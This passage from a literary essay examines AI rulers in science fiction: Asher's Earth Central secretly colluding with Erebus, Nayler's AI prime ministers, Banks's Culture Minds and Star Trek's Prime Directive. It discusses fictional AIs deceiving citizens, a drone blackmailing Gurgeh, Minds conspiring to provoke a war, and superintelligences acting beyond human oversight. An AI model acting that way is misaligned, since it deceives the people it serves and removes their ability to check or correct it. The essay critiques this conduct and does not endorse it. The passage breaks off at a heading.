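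Erebus also loses. Fiddler Randal, one of the humans it used to gain access to the Jain technology, survives as a kind of ghost inside it and sabotages it during its battles. He also recruits Orlandine, a haiman who committed murder to get her own Jain node, and she helps defeat Erebus.

"Colluded" can mean anything from letting a dangerous deserter go to actively helping it. Even letting it go is damning, because the Polity's AIs understood Jain technology better than anyone and treated it as a weapon that can wipe out intelligent life. Earth Central let its own citizens face that weapon, without telling them, in order to improve them.

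The collusion undermines the claim that AIs are less corrupt. Earth Central took no bribe and, as far as Bookstooge's account shows, wanted nothing for itself, but it probably did more damage than a corrupt official would have. It had a theory about what was good for humanity, and nobody was in a position to tell it that the theory was monstrous.

The AIs had kept their position since the Quiet War largely because people were too comfortable to revolt. Earth Central then judged this comfortable, settled population to be stagnating. If comfort was the problem, the AIs had done much to cause it, and they might have tried giving people back some of the decisions.

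Openness did not prevent any of this, because knowing who ruled did not tell people what the ruler was doing. Horace Blegg, a legendary figure who seemed to protect humanity in secret, was an earlier example of this disguised management. According to TV Tropes, Blegg eventually realizes that he is Earth Central's avatar and exists to give it a view from ground level.

After the killing, one of Earth Central's subminds, a lesser AI, takes its place and has to consider that Cormac may come back. Another reader on LibraryThing likes him as a bogeyman who keeps Earth Central honest. This gives humans a kind of check on Earth Central that they didn't have before. But it depends on one man, who once stepped through underspace without a ship, which should be impossible for a human. The other citizens are no closer to having a vote, and if Cormac dies or loses interest, the new Earth Central will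 be as unchecked as the old one was.

### Nayler's elected machines

Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) is set in a more familiar world where states deliberately hand power to AIs. The Irish Times' *The best new sci-fi/fantasy books* (2025) describes how the West handed its government to AI Prime Ministers in a process called the Rationalization, hoping for lasting peace and prosperity. The resulting bloc is called the Union. Its rival, the Federation, resembles Russia, and its President has stayed in power for decades by moving his mind from body to body.

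The AI Prime Ministers make the decisions that human politicians avoid. They restrict commerce and limit how much energy people use and what they eat (Speculiction, 2025). Parliaments still exist, but a reader's review on the books.solarpunk.moe page for *Where the Axe Is Buried* calls them rubber stamps. A republic between the two blocs has just installed its own AI leader.

In principle, this arrangement is better than Asher's, because human institutions appointed these rulers and could presumably dismiss them. But a parliament that approves whatever it receives soon loses the people and habits it would need to refuse anything, and permanent Prime Ministers never have to face it after an election. popsciencebooks' *Where the Axe is Buried* (2025) calls them benevolent dictators and describes the idea as extremely unlikely, though useful for thinking about politics.

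Then one of Nayler's AIs begins to malfunction, and its measures bring the West into conflict with the Federation. Both blocs are failing by the end. The malfunction may be harder to catch than the harm Earth Central did on purpose, for a reason it could state. Nayler's governments were set up to impose painful measures that voters would have rejected, so when a new measure seems harsh or strange, people can't easily tell whether it is wise policy or a fault.

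Nayler also writes about a dissident, Zoya Velikanova, whom the Federation exiled to the Siberian forest after its police shot out one of her eyes with a rubber bullet. Her book, *The Forever Argument*, is dangerous to own in the Federation, but Strange Horizons notes that people in the Union buy it at airports. Zoya no longer believes that writing it did any good.

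## Citizens under the Minds in Banks's Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture is a loose federation of ships and artificial worlds where thirty trillion people live among superintelligences called Minds. Nobody outranks all the others, as one AI does in Asher's Polity. The Culture has no money, no laws and no government in the usual sense, and anyone can call a vote on any question. But the Minds run almost everything that keeps people alive, and readers disagree about whether the people are the Minds' fellow citizens or their pets.

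According to his account in Strange Horizons, Banks wanted his character Zakalwe, a supreme warrior, to fight for the good side, so he invented the Culture as an employer that was mostly right but still willing to use such a man. The idea soon outgrew that purpose. Norman's doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, describes the series as Banks's vision of his "personal utopia".

### Life without money or laws

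In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks writes that the Culture's people descend from seven or eight humanoid species, and he calls them human. Most live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity and can hold 50 billion people each. An AI, often a Mind, runs each ring's transport, factories and communications from the Hub at its centre. Other people live on General Systems Vehicles, enormous ships with millions aboard. A Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body. The ship can run without humans or drones (independent robots of roughly human intelligence), and Banks describes the status of both as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

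Machines too simple to be conscious do the necessary work, so the Culture exploits neither people nor AIs. Goods are so plentiful that money would be useless. People stay healthy and usually live for about 350 to 400 years. Nearly everyone inherits a redesigned body, usually with glands that release drugs on command, though some people prefer to stay closer to the human baseline.

Manners take the place of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations and find sarcastic articles about themselves on the network. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent a second killing. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero, Jernau Morat Gurgeh, tells a foreigner that crime is rare because people have few motives for it. He adds that it is hard to get away with anything when everyone carries a terminal, a device that connects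 them to the Minds.

Most would-be tyrants are content to rule in elaborate virtual games. Those who want real power can leave for another civilization, but they lose access to Culture technology. Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with outsiders, supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. A few AIs also turn out badly, and they can choose redesign, a limited role or a similarly restricted exile.

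### Votes that machines carry out

Any citizen can propose a referendum at any time, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub or another machine usually carries out the decision and monitors it, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks says the Culture tries to give people less power the more they want it.

Voting matters less on a ship, because passengers can't outvote the Mind that controls it. They can make requests, and Banks's examples are a detour to watch a supernova or more parkland on board, which a guardian would hardly mind either way. He says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

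Before the Culture fought the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to go to war. The minority declared itself neutral and split away as the Peace faction. Many of its members stayed out after the war because the majority would not renounce the future use of force. The faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, so a large part of the Culture refused to go along with the rest. Humans also far outnumber Minds, so in principle they could win any vote. But Banks gives no example of a vote in which humans overruled the Minds, and they would have to rely on machines to carry out such a decision.

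Commentators mostly doubt that the people govern. Damnjanović (2023) calls the Culture "mostly governed by Minds", and Kirkus Reviews calls it "subtly controlled" by them. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, says the AIs hold all the power. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, finds that the Culture has much in common with anarchist thought, since intelligent machines handle most community affairs and leave people free for other things. But he also argues that the novels raise challenges for which existing schools of anarchism are unprepared. One such challenge is that anarchists have usually objected to people who rule through police, armies or property, while a Hub can do without all three and still be the only one able to carry out what the residents decide.

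Banks thought life in space would favour freedom. A state can surround a rebellious town, but a self-sufficient ship can leave, and if the state destroys the ship, it loses whatever the ship was worth. The people aboard depend on each other for survival, so they share what they have. Banks sums this up as "socialism within, anarchy without".

This argument is stronger for a ship's Mind than for the passengers. A Mind can leave the Culture with its ship, but passengers who want to leave the Mind can't take the ship. They can only move to another ship or habitat, which will probably have its own Mind.

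### Why the Minds bother with people

AIs have designed the Culture's new AIs for nearly all of its history, within what Banks says are very broad limits. A new AI must want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and must find its own existence rewarding. It has no order to guard people from harm, so it has no reason to take away their kitchen knives, as Williamson's humanoids do. But Banks also lists no duty to obey people or look after them, so their safety depends on what the Minds happen to care about.

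*Look to Windward* (2000), a later Culture novel, suggests why the Minds care for people. As Fetlińska explains, its narrator says that anyone building a mind likely to outgrow their own would be foolish to make one that hated them. The Culture's AIs therefore inherit something of the character of the civilization that made them. Some other civilizations tried to build "perfect AIs" that inherited nothing from their makers. These AIs almost immediately Sublimed, leaving the material universe without either conquering their makers or looking after them.

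A Mind's attachment to humans can be strong. In *Excession* (1996), one ship says it had a duty to get to know the people aboard and soon found them fascinating. It kept up with some of them after they left and gossiped with other ships about whose careers and love affairs had turned out well. The Minds also have a richer life apart from humans in what they call Infinite Fun, where they spend much of their time inventing universes with different physical laws and playing in them. They can enjoy human company without needing it, so their affection is probably the main thing that protects people.

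### *Excession* and the restraints on the Minds

Three things might stop a Mind from abusing its position. Minds have a taboo against reading other minds, they care what other Minds think of them, and any part of the Culture can secede. *Excession* puts all three under strain.

A black sphere that seems older than the universe appears at the edge of Culture space and resists every attempt to examine it. The Interesting Times Gang, an informal group of Minds that handles emergencies, takes charge. The Affront, an expanding species that is systematically cruel to its subjects and its own females, steals mothballed Culture warships and uses them to claim the sphere. But some members of the Gang have manipulated the Affront into the theft because they want an excuse for war. They think somebody has a moral duty to end the Affront's cruelty.

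The Gang also sends for the *Sleeper Service*, an enormous ship that has officially left the Culture. In return, the ship demands that a man named Byr Genar-Hofoen come aboard to meet Dajeil, his former lover. She has lived alone on the ship for forty years and has suspended her pregnancy throughout. They were each pregnant by the other when he was unfaithful, and she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. The ship blames itself for encouraging the affair.

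Near the sphere, the *Sleeper Service* reveals 80,000 warships it controls. The sphere sends out a wave of destructive energy and stops it only when the ship transmits a complete copy of its own mind. The sphere then vanishes, and the short war ends. Dajeil decides to have her child and stays on the ship, which sets out for another galaxy. Genar-Hofoen, who prefers the Affront's company to the Culture's, gets an Affronter body as his reward and goes back to live with the Affront.

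The Culture's taboo against reading minds protects people well, but not completely. According to Fetlińska, thought and memory are almost the only private property the Culture recognizes, and even thinking about reading another's mind is the worst of bad manners. One ship, the *Grey Area*, does it anyway. The other ships shun it and call it Meatfucker, and TV Tropes notes that they treat its habit as comparable to bestiality. They otherwise leave it alone, even though it breaks their society's strongest taboo, whereas a human who kills someone gets a slap-drone for life.

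The taboo also covers machines, so a Mind may not look inside another Mind to check whether it is plotting, which makes conspiracies easier to keep secret. The taboo does not stop a Mind from predicting what people will do, and a Mind that has watched somebody for decades hardly needs to read their thoughts to do so.

Reputation has a similar weakness, because a Mind can lose it only over something the others find out. Several Minds do suspect the conspirators, but the war has begun by the time they expose them. They don't suspect the *Sleeper Service*, although it has been building a fleet. The conspirators also think they are doing right, and may expect other Minds to agree eventually. SelfAwarePatterns (2026) finds the Minds of this novel as fallible, petty and emotional as the biological characters, only on a larger scale. Such Minds may well care about their reputation, but they can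 also persuade themselves that a good cause will excuse them.

Secession works best for the Minds. The *Sleeper Service* officially left the Culture, which let it escape its neighbours' attention and arm itself with warships. It carried people in Storage, a long sleep they had arranged to wake from later, and posed their bodies in scenes from famous paintings and battles. It had their permission for the posing, but nothing suggests that it told them about the warships.

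The people of the Culture had voted on the Idiran war, but hardly any of them knew that a group of Minds was arranging this one. Like Earth Central when it colluded with Erebus, the conspirators had a respectable motive and decided alone that a good end justified other people's deaths. The Culture did better than the Polity in one respect, because other Minds were strong enough to investigate the conspirators.

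The epilogue reveals that the sphere is intelligent. It was carrying travellers between universes and judging whether the civilizations it met were ready to learn of something beyond their own. It decides that they are not and leaves without telling them, so this time the Minds are the ones who don't know that something more powerful is holding back.

### How the Minds recruit Gurgeh

*The Player of Games* shows how a Mind can get what it wants from a citizen without reading his thoughts or giving him an order. Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best board game players, is bored. Special Circumstances, the secret branch of Contact, asks whether he would consider a long journey, but will not explain its purpose unless he agrees to go.

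While Gurgeh hesitates over the job, he talks to Mawhrin-Skel, a bitter little drone that Special Circumstances has supposedly expelled for its unstable personality. It offers to help him cheat so that he can win a game more perfectly than anyone ever has. He accepts, but the attempt fails. The drone has recorded everything and threatens to publish it unless he takes the job and makes the drone's reinstatement a condition, so he agrees.

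Gurgeh spends two years travelling to the Empire of Azad, a brutal state where people compete for rank and office in an immensely complicated game, also called Azad. The winner of the main tournament becomes Emperor. Gurgeh plays better than anyone expects, even though his opponents conspire against him and a bet on one match would have the loser castrated. The final takes place in a castle on a planet regularly circled by a wall of fire. Facing defeat, the Emperor has his men disable the castle's fire defences and then tries to shoot Gurgeh. Gurgeh's drone companion, Flere-Imsaho, deflects the shot, which kills the Emperor instead.

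Afterwards Flere-Imsaho tells Gurgeh that the Culture sent him to bring down the Empire, and that it has now collapsed. An outsider had nearly won the game that was supposed to show who deserved to rule. The novel's last sentences reveal that the narrator is Flere-Imsaho, who had also been Mawhrin-Skel. The drone that blackmailed Gurgeh was therefore working for the people who offered him the job, though he never finds this out.

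Gurgeh knows that he is under pressure, but he thinks it comes from a criminal acting alone. As he sees it, he cheated because he wanted to, and then chose a journey over disgrace. He believes that he has a secret to keep from Special Circumstances, which arranged the whole thing. The Minds knew that he was proud and bored, and only had to offer him the right temptation at the right time, without openly threatening him or changing his values.

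Gurgeh could have refused to cheat, or confessed. The Culture has no court to punish him, so the penalty for cheating would have been embarrassment. But where nobody needs money or goes to prison, reputation is one of the few things a person can lose, and Gurgeh is famous for playing well. The Culture's mild punishments did not protect him from blackmail, and may even have made the threat worse.

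Villafranca, the canal engineer in Asimov's story, complained that the Machine had given him different figures, but Gurgeh has nothing to complain about because every decision looks like his own. He nearly died in a plot that nobody had described to him. One defence is that he was wasting his life and the journey gave him a contest worthy of his talent. One reader even suggests that his growth was the real purpose and the Empire's fall a pleasant side effect. But if the Minds thought the journey was good for him, they could have told him what it was for and let him decide.

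The Minds seem to have had second thoughts about their methods. TV Tropes cites a line in *Excession* that calls the Azad affair a debacle and mentions a committee report afterward on "allowed subterfuges". If so, the Minds drew up rules about when they may deceive others, but there is no sign that citizens like Gurgeh had a say.

### The case for trusting the Minds

Rulers on Earth have usually coerced people to get labour, land, taxes, soldiers or something else they wanted. The Minds have machines for the labour and can build whatever living space they need. They could fill the galaxy with copies of themselves, but Banks thinks an intelligent machine would find that mad and boring, because a universe with nothing new in it would be no fun. A Mind has little reason to oppress people if they have nothing it lacks.

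The Culture also has many Minds, and they argue with each other. A person who dislikes one ship can move to another, and in peacetime up to a tenth of the population may be travelling in space at any time. No single AI can impose its theory of what is good for humanity on everyone, the way Earth Central did. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks’ Culture Novels* (2017) belongs to this hopeful tradition of reading Banks.

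Other readers defend the Minds as more competent than humans. One compares the Idiran war to a chess game against Garry Kasparov with your life at stake, in which any sensible person would let a computer choose the moves. On this view, humans in command of the Culture would have lost the war and their freedom with it.

This case explains everyday life in the Culture better than it explains the novels' plots. A Mind has no reason to stop someone from moving house, taking drugs or changing sex. But the conspirators in *Excession* wanted a war, and for all their abundance they still needed a pretext to get one. Special Circumstances wanted a human champion whose success would discredit an empire. The Minds rarely manipulate people in the Culture because they rarely want anything from them, but people have little protection when a Mind does want something.

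### Jacobs on language and control

Alan Jacobs's *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) examines how the Minds can shape people before any conflict begins. Their main tool is Marain, the Culture's language, which Minds designed to encourage certain ways of thinking. In the Empire, Gurgeh speaks only the local language for a long time, and his drone, Flere-Imsaho, notices that his personality is changing. After he returns to Marain, he starts to play Azad in the Culture's style, without a hierarchy among his pieces. Flere-Imsaho suspects that people overrate Marain, but defers to the greater minds who admire it.

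Jacobs also lists entertainment and hormones among the resources that Minds oversee, though the hormones are a less convincing example because people control their own drug glands. He points out that the Minds often fail to predict how other civilizations will behave, and suggests that the Minds mainly understand people who speak their language and live in their world. If he is right, peace inside the Culture comes as much from ten thousand years of preparation as from wisdom.

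People in the Culture can still surprise their guardians. In *Look to Windward*, a famous composer is to give a concert on an Orbital, in a stadium with too few seats. Anyone can hear a perfect simulation, but people want to be there, so they trade favours for tickets. They invite people they can't stand to dinner and even agree to go camping with them. The Orbital's Hub Mind remarks with delight that they have reinvented money. It allows the trade, which hardly threatens its position. The Mind later decides to destroy itself, and according to Jacobs, it first makes sure that its chosen successor will look after the Orbital. The residents apparently don't choose their new guardian, just as they didn't choose the old one.

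Jacobs thinks the Culture needs trouble elsewhere to give its life a purpose, and concludes that "Utopia requires enemies". Banks partly agrees. He says people would find a life of enjoyment alone slightly empty, and that Contact's good works among other civilizations let them feel vicariously useful.

### Yudkowsky on who the story is about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, objects to this search for purpose in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He argues that the Minds could do Contact's good works faster and better, so giving people small parts in that work does not make them necessary. If relieving suffering justifies life in the Culture, he asks, what will happen when nobody is left to rescue?

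Yudkowsky's main objection is that human-level people with human emotions should not share a playing field with superintelligences, even if the Minds never manipulate anyone. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the human children contribute little. He expects that many people would prefer to have everything the Culture offers, including its health, wealth and freedom, without any Minds nearby, because they would remain the main characters in their own history. He would like people to grow gradually into Minds themselves, or at least to decide for themselves what new minds to create.

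The thought experiment separates freedom from importance. Gurgeh lost freedom because somebody deceived him, but a citizen whom nobody deceives might still feel that everything important belongs to the Minds. The experiment also assumes that the Culture's wealth and safety could exist without the Minds, which their defenders deny. One reader replied to *Amputation of Destiny* that human civilizations have always produced people who want to seize power, and that the Culture needs the Minds to stop them.

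The same reader argued that Minds would keep humans around for economic reasons, since even a less productive partner is worth trading with. Another replied that trade gives no reason to keep a human if the human's resources could support another Mind instead. Suppose a Mind can make either 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets from a certain amount of resources, and a human can make one of either from the same amount. Two Minds, each dividing its effort equally, would make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. If a human making one widget replaced one of the Minds, the total would fall to 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. The reply fits the novels, where people survive because the Minds like them.

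Citizens of the Culture can catch up with the Minds in some ways. Some copy their personalities into AIs, and people in earlier ages favored much closer links between humans and machines. Banks treats the current preference for a more ordinary human life as a fashion that will probably pass. Yudkowsky finds it strange that people who could change so much get no cleverer in four hundred years. Another reader's explanation is that people who want to become something greater keep leaving for the Sublime, so those who remain are the ones who like being human.

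### The pets objection

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) deliberately reads the series against Banks's intentions. It starts from how alike the citizens are. Gurgeh counts as a rare misfit, though Earth is full of competitive men uninterested in other people. Nobody raises an army of clones, although the technology exists and resources are free. The essay concludes that the Minds must control the population, probably through its genes, and have locked in the values of the Minds who founded the Culture. In its view, they indulge people like pets and keep them away from real influence. It calls Special Circumstances a sham because a Mind could build better agents than any human, which would mean that Gurgeh risked his life to do a job a machine could have done.

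Some of this evidence is weak. The essay says that the Culture has no sociopaths, but Banks mentions murderers and megalomaniacs, and says that Contact employs a few of the Culture's antisocial people. The essay also puts the Culture's population at five orders of magnitude above Earth's, but the Culture's thirty trillion people are only about 3,700 times Earth's eight billion. One of the ships in the original version was an AI's invention, which the author admitted to a reader and removed. The absence of clone armies may not need a secret explanation. Banks counts depriving a child of education as mistreatment, and says that people close to the child may step in, usually with a Mind's help and after a small-scale vote. People would presumably also step in if someone tried to bring up a thousand obedient clones.

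Readers who replied to the essay disputed its conclusions more than its facts. One cited two groups in *Look to Windward* who argue for centuries about a huge cable-car system as evidence that people there still disagree. Another accepted that the Culture probably locks in some values, but thought any society must do so to keep out a cult bent on exterminating everyone else. This reader would also welcome a genetic change that prevented sociopathy. Neither reader fully answers the complaint that the Minds, rather than the people, decided which values to keep.

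Another reply accepted the comparison with pets. On this view, the Minds treat people like beloved family dogs, giving them comfort, kindness and medical care that a dog could never invent, but hardly any control over what matters. The Minds disapprove of the *Grey Area* as neighbours disapprove of a bad owner, but none will risk a fight to stop it.

Most people in the Culture follow a custom of choosing to die after about four centuries, although they could live much longer. They see death as something that gives life its shape. One critic of the novels called this a disease of the whole civilization, and asked why Minds that can edit a brain don't cure it. A defender answered that the Culture regards a mind as inviolable, so it has to accept the decision. This deference makes citizens harder to compare to pets, since a vet would not respect a dog's wishes in the same way. The critic replied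 that the Minds could at least try persuasion, or encourage everyone to store a copy of their mind. Another reader suspected that the Minds had engineered the custom in the first place.

Genar-Hofoen's new body also counts against the comparison, since the Minds let him live as a member of a species whose cruelty some Minds had tried to end by war. But they offered him the body in exchange for doing a job, and he accepted without knowing about the plot around it.

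One reader replied by proposing a different kind of guardian, a superintelligence that commits to staying out of human affairs except to stop other superintelligences. People would make their own history, but the guardian would do nothing about their plagues and wars. The reader admitted that this was too strict, and suggested allowing a little more help at a time until the balance seemed right.

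## The Prime Directive and the Culture's Contact section

The reader who wanted a guardian to stay out of human affairs at first, and then to help a little more at a time, wanted a policy between two that science fiction had already tried. The officers of *Star Trek* start from a rule against interfering with weaker peoples and keep finding reasons to break it. Banks summed up the Culture's policy towards other civilizations as "when in doubt, intervene", which Norman calls the exact opposite of the *Star Trek* rule.

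The stronger party in *Star Trek* is mostly human. Its crews have faster ships and better medicine than the people they visit, but they are no more intelligent. The series can therefore show what happens to a promise not to interfere when it is painful to keep, but only some of its lessons apply to machines.

### What the Prime Directive forbids

The Prime Directive binds Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the United Federation of Planets, an alliance of worlds that includes Earth. *Strange New Worlds 101*, a guide on the official *Star Trek* site, quotes the version in the episode "Bread and Circuses" (1968). Under that version, a crew visiting a less developed planet may not reveal its identity or mission, interfere with the planet's social development, or mention space, other worlds or more advanced civilizations.

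Viewers first saw a written text of the Prime Directive in 2021, in an episode of *Star Trek: Prodigy*, and the fan-written encyclopedia Memory Alpha reproduces it. The text also protects cultural and technological development, and a second section covers peoples who have reached a comparable level or already know about other worlds. Starfleet may deal with them openly, but it must first study their laws and customs, then follow them, and it must not interfere in their social development. The usual dividing line is warp drive, the engine that allows faster-than-light travel, so a people can end its isolation by inventing one.

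Ordinary Federation citizens are exempt from the Prime Directive. A civilian can land on a primitive planet and change it, and a starship crew is not allowed to remove him by force.

The rule becomes stricter over the fictional history. In 2151, Captain Archer has only the example of the Vulcans, who avoid contact with peoples that lack warp drive. In the 2230s a version called General Order 1 exists, but captains have more discretion. *Discovery's General Order One Is Likely Evolving Into the Prime Directive* (2019) quotes Erika Lippoldt, who co-wrote two episodes that deal with the order, on this difference. The rule gets the name "Prime Directive" in 2259, after Captain Pike reveals his ship to a planet on the edge of civil war. By the late twenty-fourth century it has 47 sub-orders.

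Captain Kirk says in "The Omega Glory" (1968) that a captain swears to give up his life and even his crew rather than violate the Prime Directive. In practice, captains decide how it applies and record their reasons in the ship's log. Starfleet can punish a violation with anything from a reprimand to a court martial, but it often does nothing. In "The Drumhead" (1991), a retired admiral accuses Captain Picard of nine violations, and Picard replies that his reports explain the circumstances of each.

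### Kirk and the computer Landru

"The Return of the Archons" (1967), the first episode to mention the rule, takes place on a planet that already has a guardian. Kirk and the crew of the *Enterprise* are looking for the *Archon*, a ship that disappeared there a century earlier. The people are placid and obedient, except during a night of rioting called the Red Hour. They belong to "the Body" and serve an unseen ruler, Landru, who takes over the minds of those who resist. The real Landru, who died six thousand years ago, had ended a period of war by returning his people to a simpler life, and had programmed a computer to keep them there.

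The computer attacks the *Enterprise* and tries to absorb its crew. When Spock, Kirk's first officer, reminds him of the Prime Directive, Kirk answers that it protects "a living, growing culture" and that this one is neither. He then tells the computer that it has harmed the people it exists to protect by starving the Body of creativity. The computer accepts the argument and destroys itself. Kirk leaves a team of specialists to help the planet. Their first report describes domestic quarrels and fist fights, which they take as a good sign.

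Kirk had decent evidence that some residents wanted to be rid of Landru, since an underground resistance helped him. But his exception could apply to almost any stable society. Earth Central also thought its people were stagnating, and used that to justify colluding with Erebus. Kirk uses the exception again in "The Apple" (1967), where healthy, contented and apparently ageless people feed a machine called Vaal that looks after them. Spock objects, but Kirk destroys the machine. Landru and Vaal were both attacking his ship, so he badly needed a reason to act when he judged each culture.

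### Drema IV

*The Next Generation*, set about a century after Kirk, raises the harder problem of natural disasters. In "Pen Pals" (1989), Data, an android officer on Picard's *Enterprise*, picks up a weak radio signal from the planet Drema IV, in which a little girl called Sarjenka asks whether anyone is out there. He answers, and they talk for weeks before he tells Picard. Her planet is breaking apart, and everyone on it will die.

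The senior officers debate what to do in Picard's quarters. In his *Star Trek* rewatch, DeCandido (2011) calls this possibly the best discussion of the Prime Directive in the franchise. Data protests that these are "a people, not a subject for philosophical debate", as TrekToday recounts, and the ship's doctor agrees. Picard argues that if the crew may prevent an earthquake, they might next feel obliged to end a war or overthrow an oppressive government. He also suggests that the rule protects crews from their own feelings. He orders Data to cut the link, but gives way when they all hear Sarjenka begging Data to answer.

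The crew treats her plea as a distress call, which gives them an exception to the Prime Directive. They stop the earthquakes by breaking up the crystal deposits that cause them. Data has meanwhile brought the frightened girl aboard, so the ship's doctor erases her memory of him before he takes her home.

Picard reversed his decision without answering his own argument for it. Sarjenka was in just as much danger before he heard her voice, and the people of a planet without radio would presumably have been left to die. The distress-call exception respects a people's wishes better than Kirk's test of growth does, since somebody has at least asked for help. But under a rule that forbids any mention of other worlds, most people don't know there is anyone to ask.

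### A god called the Picard

In "Who Watches the Watchers" (1989), concealment causes the trouble. Federation anthropologists are secretly studying the Bronze Age people of Mintaka III from a post behind a holographic cliff. When the equipment fails, a villager named Liko sees inside and is badly injured. The ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, saves his life on the *Enterprise* and tries to erase his memory, but the attempt fails. He goes home and tells everyone that a god called the Picard has brought him back to life.

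One of the anthropologists advises Picard to appear to the villagers and give them some sensible commandments, since they will have a religion in any case. Picard refuses because the Mintakans gave up belief in the supernatural long ago and he won't restore it. He brings their leader, Nuria, aboard and shows her the planet from space. She asks him to revive villagers who drowned in a flood, so he takes her to the sickbay, where she watches the doctors fail to save a patient. Liko still believes Picard is a god and shoots him with an arrow to prove that Picard is immortal. Picard nearly dies, and Liko changes his mind. SlashFilm's *General Order One* points out that the villagers now know about aliens but will not build a religion around them, and suggests that most people would prefer this result.

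The secrecy required by the Prime Directive had made the harm worse, because nobody would explain the rescue to Liko and he had to come up with his own explanation. Telling the Mintakans the truth broke the directive but protected their way of thinking better than hiding had.

### The last village of Boraal II

In "Homeward" (1994), the atmosphere of Boraal II will disappear within 38 hours and kill its pre-industrial population. Nikolai Rozhenko, a Federation observer living among them, asks to save at least one village, but Picard refuses (TrekCore's *Homeward*). He obeys the Prime Directive until the planet is dead, and the crew watches from orbit as everyone outside the village dies.

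Nikolai has secretly moved his village into the ship's holodeck, a room that simulates places. According to Jammer's Reviews' *Star Trek*, he did it while the villagers slept and planned to keep them there until the *Enterprise* found them another planet. Since the villagers are already aboard, Picard agrees to finish the rescue. Nikolai and his foster brother Worf, one of Picard's officers, lead the villagers on a simulated trek while the ship travels to Vacca VI. When the simulation flickers, Worf tells them it is an omen.

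Vorin, who keeps the village's written history, wanders out of the holodeck and learns the truth. Crusher can't erase his memory. He can stay on the ship among strangers, or go home and never tell anyone what he has seen. He kills himself. The others settle on Vacca VI, believing they walked there. Nikolai stays with them and with the woman who is expecting his child.

The Prime Directive exists to protect a people's development, but following it in this case would have let all the villagers die. Nikolai's rescue saved them, though it led to Vorin's death and gave them a false history. The villagers did not choose any of this. They now live under mild, disguised management, and one man among them knows where they are. The digital people in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* face a similar choice over whether to save humans who may not want saving.

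### The Organians stop a war

"Errand of Mercy" (1967) puts Kirk in the weaker position. The Federation and the Klingon Empire are going to war, and he is sent to keep the Klingons from using the planet Organia as a base. The Organians seem to be peaceful villagers with simple technology. Kirk offers them schools, hospitals and weapons if they will accept Federation help, but they politely decline. The Klingons occupy the planet and announce the execution of hundreds of hostages, and Kirk is disgusted when the Organians still won't fight.

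As the two fleets prepare for battle, the Organians make every weapon on both sides too hot to hold. They are beings of pure energy who, according to Trekipedia, had taken human form to make things easier for their visitors. The hostages are alive. Ayelborne, their spokesman, announces that he is also standing on the home planets of both powers and is stopping the war. Kirk and the Klingon commander both protest that he has no right to interfere. Ayelborne asks Kirk whether he is defending a right to wage war and kill millions of innocent people, and Kirk has no good answer. He later admits he was furious with the Organians for stopping a war he didn't want.

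The Organians stopped the Federation and the Klingon Empire from fighting a war but left their other choices alone. They also told both sides what they had done. By Starfleet's standards, they interfered with the social development of two civilizations, but they seem to have been right to do it.

But the peace only covered open war. In "A Private Little War" (1968), the Klingons secretly give better guns to one side on the primitive planet Neural, and Kirk arms the other side to keep the balance. A similar policy leads to forty years of war in "Too Short a Season" (1988), where a Starfleet officer had armed two factions equally, expecting a stalemate.

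### What carries over to machines

Any guardian, whether a captain or a computer, that interprets its own rule can find exceptions when it wants to act. Secrecy is also a problem for both, since a hidden guardian must either let people suffer or deceive them about the help they get.

Other features of the Prime Directive depend on the captains being human. Admirals don't need to be more intelligent than Picard to read his log, see what he did, and take away his ship, but nobody in Two Rivers could demote a humanoid. Picard proved he was mortal by bleeding, whereas blood from a superintelligence's artificial body wouldn't show that the superintelligence could die. The Mintakans can also catch up with the Federation by learning what it knows, but a baseline human can't become the equal of a Culture Mind by studying.

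A captain should hesitate partly because he can't foresee what his help will do in a hundred years. A superintelligence might foresee this much better, which would weaken the argument from humility. But the objection from non-domination gets stronger, because people would find it even harder to refuse a superintelligence's help or undo it.

### Contact and Special Circumstances

Contact finds, studies and evaluates other civilizations, and deals with them if that seems wise. It is a small part of the Culture, and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships. Banks says Contact prefers to help other civilizations develop their own potential. It generally doesn't encourage immigration, which would drain their most talented people and look too much like colonialism in disguise.

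Contact also keeps the Culture's own would-be tyrants from harming weaker peoples. The Federation does nearly the reverse, restraining its officers but leaving private citizens free to interfere.

Special Circumstances, the covert arm that sent Gurgeh to Azad, does the work that Contact's diplomats can't do openly. It uses spies, blackmail and hired soldiers such as Zakalwe to change how other societies develop. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks said that this dirty work was justified, and that the justification always had "something to do with statistics". The Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing.

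Banks doesn't give the calculation, but its outline is fairly clear. Contact would need records of many civilizations it had influenced and of others it had left alone. It would compare how much war, disease and oppression each group suffered over the following centuries. The groups would have to be alike at the start, because if Contact helped only the most promising societies, they might do better for reasons unrelated to its help. Contact would also have to decide what counts as a good outcome, and whether a peaceful hierarchy is better than a turbulent democracy can't be settled with statistics.

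Picard draws the opposite conclusion from history in "Symbiosis" (1988), where he says that interference with less developed civilizations is "invariably disastrous", however well intentioned. The two policies therefore rest on different factual claims as well as different principles. The stories can't show which claim is right, because their writers choose the outcomes.

### Earth as a control

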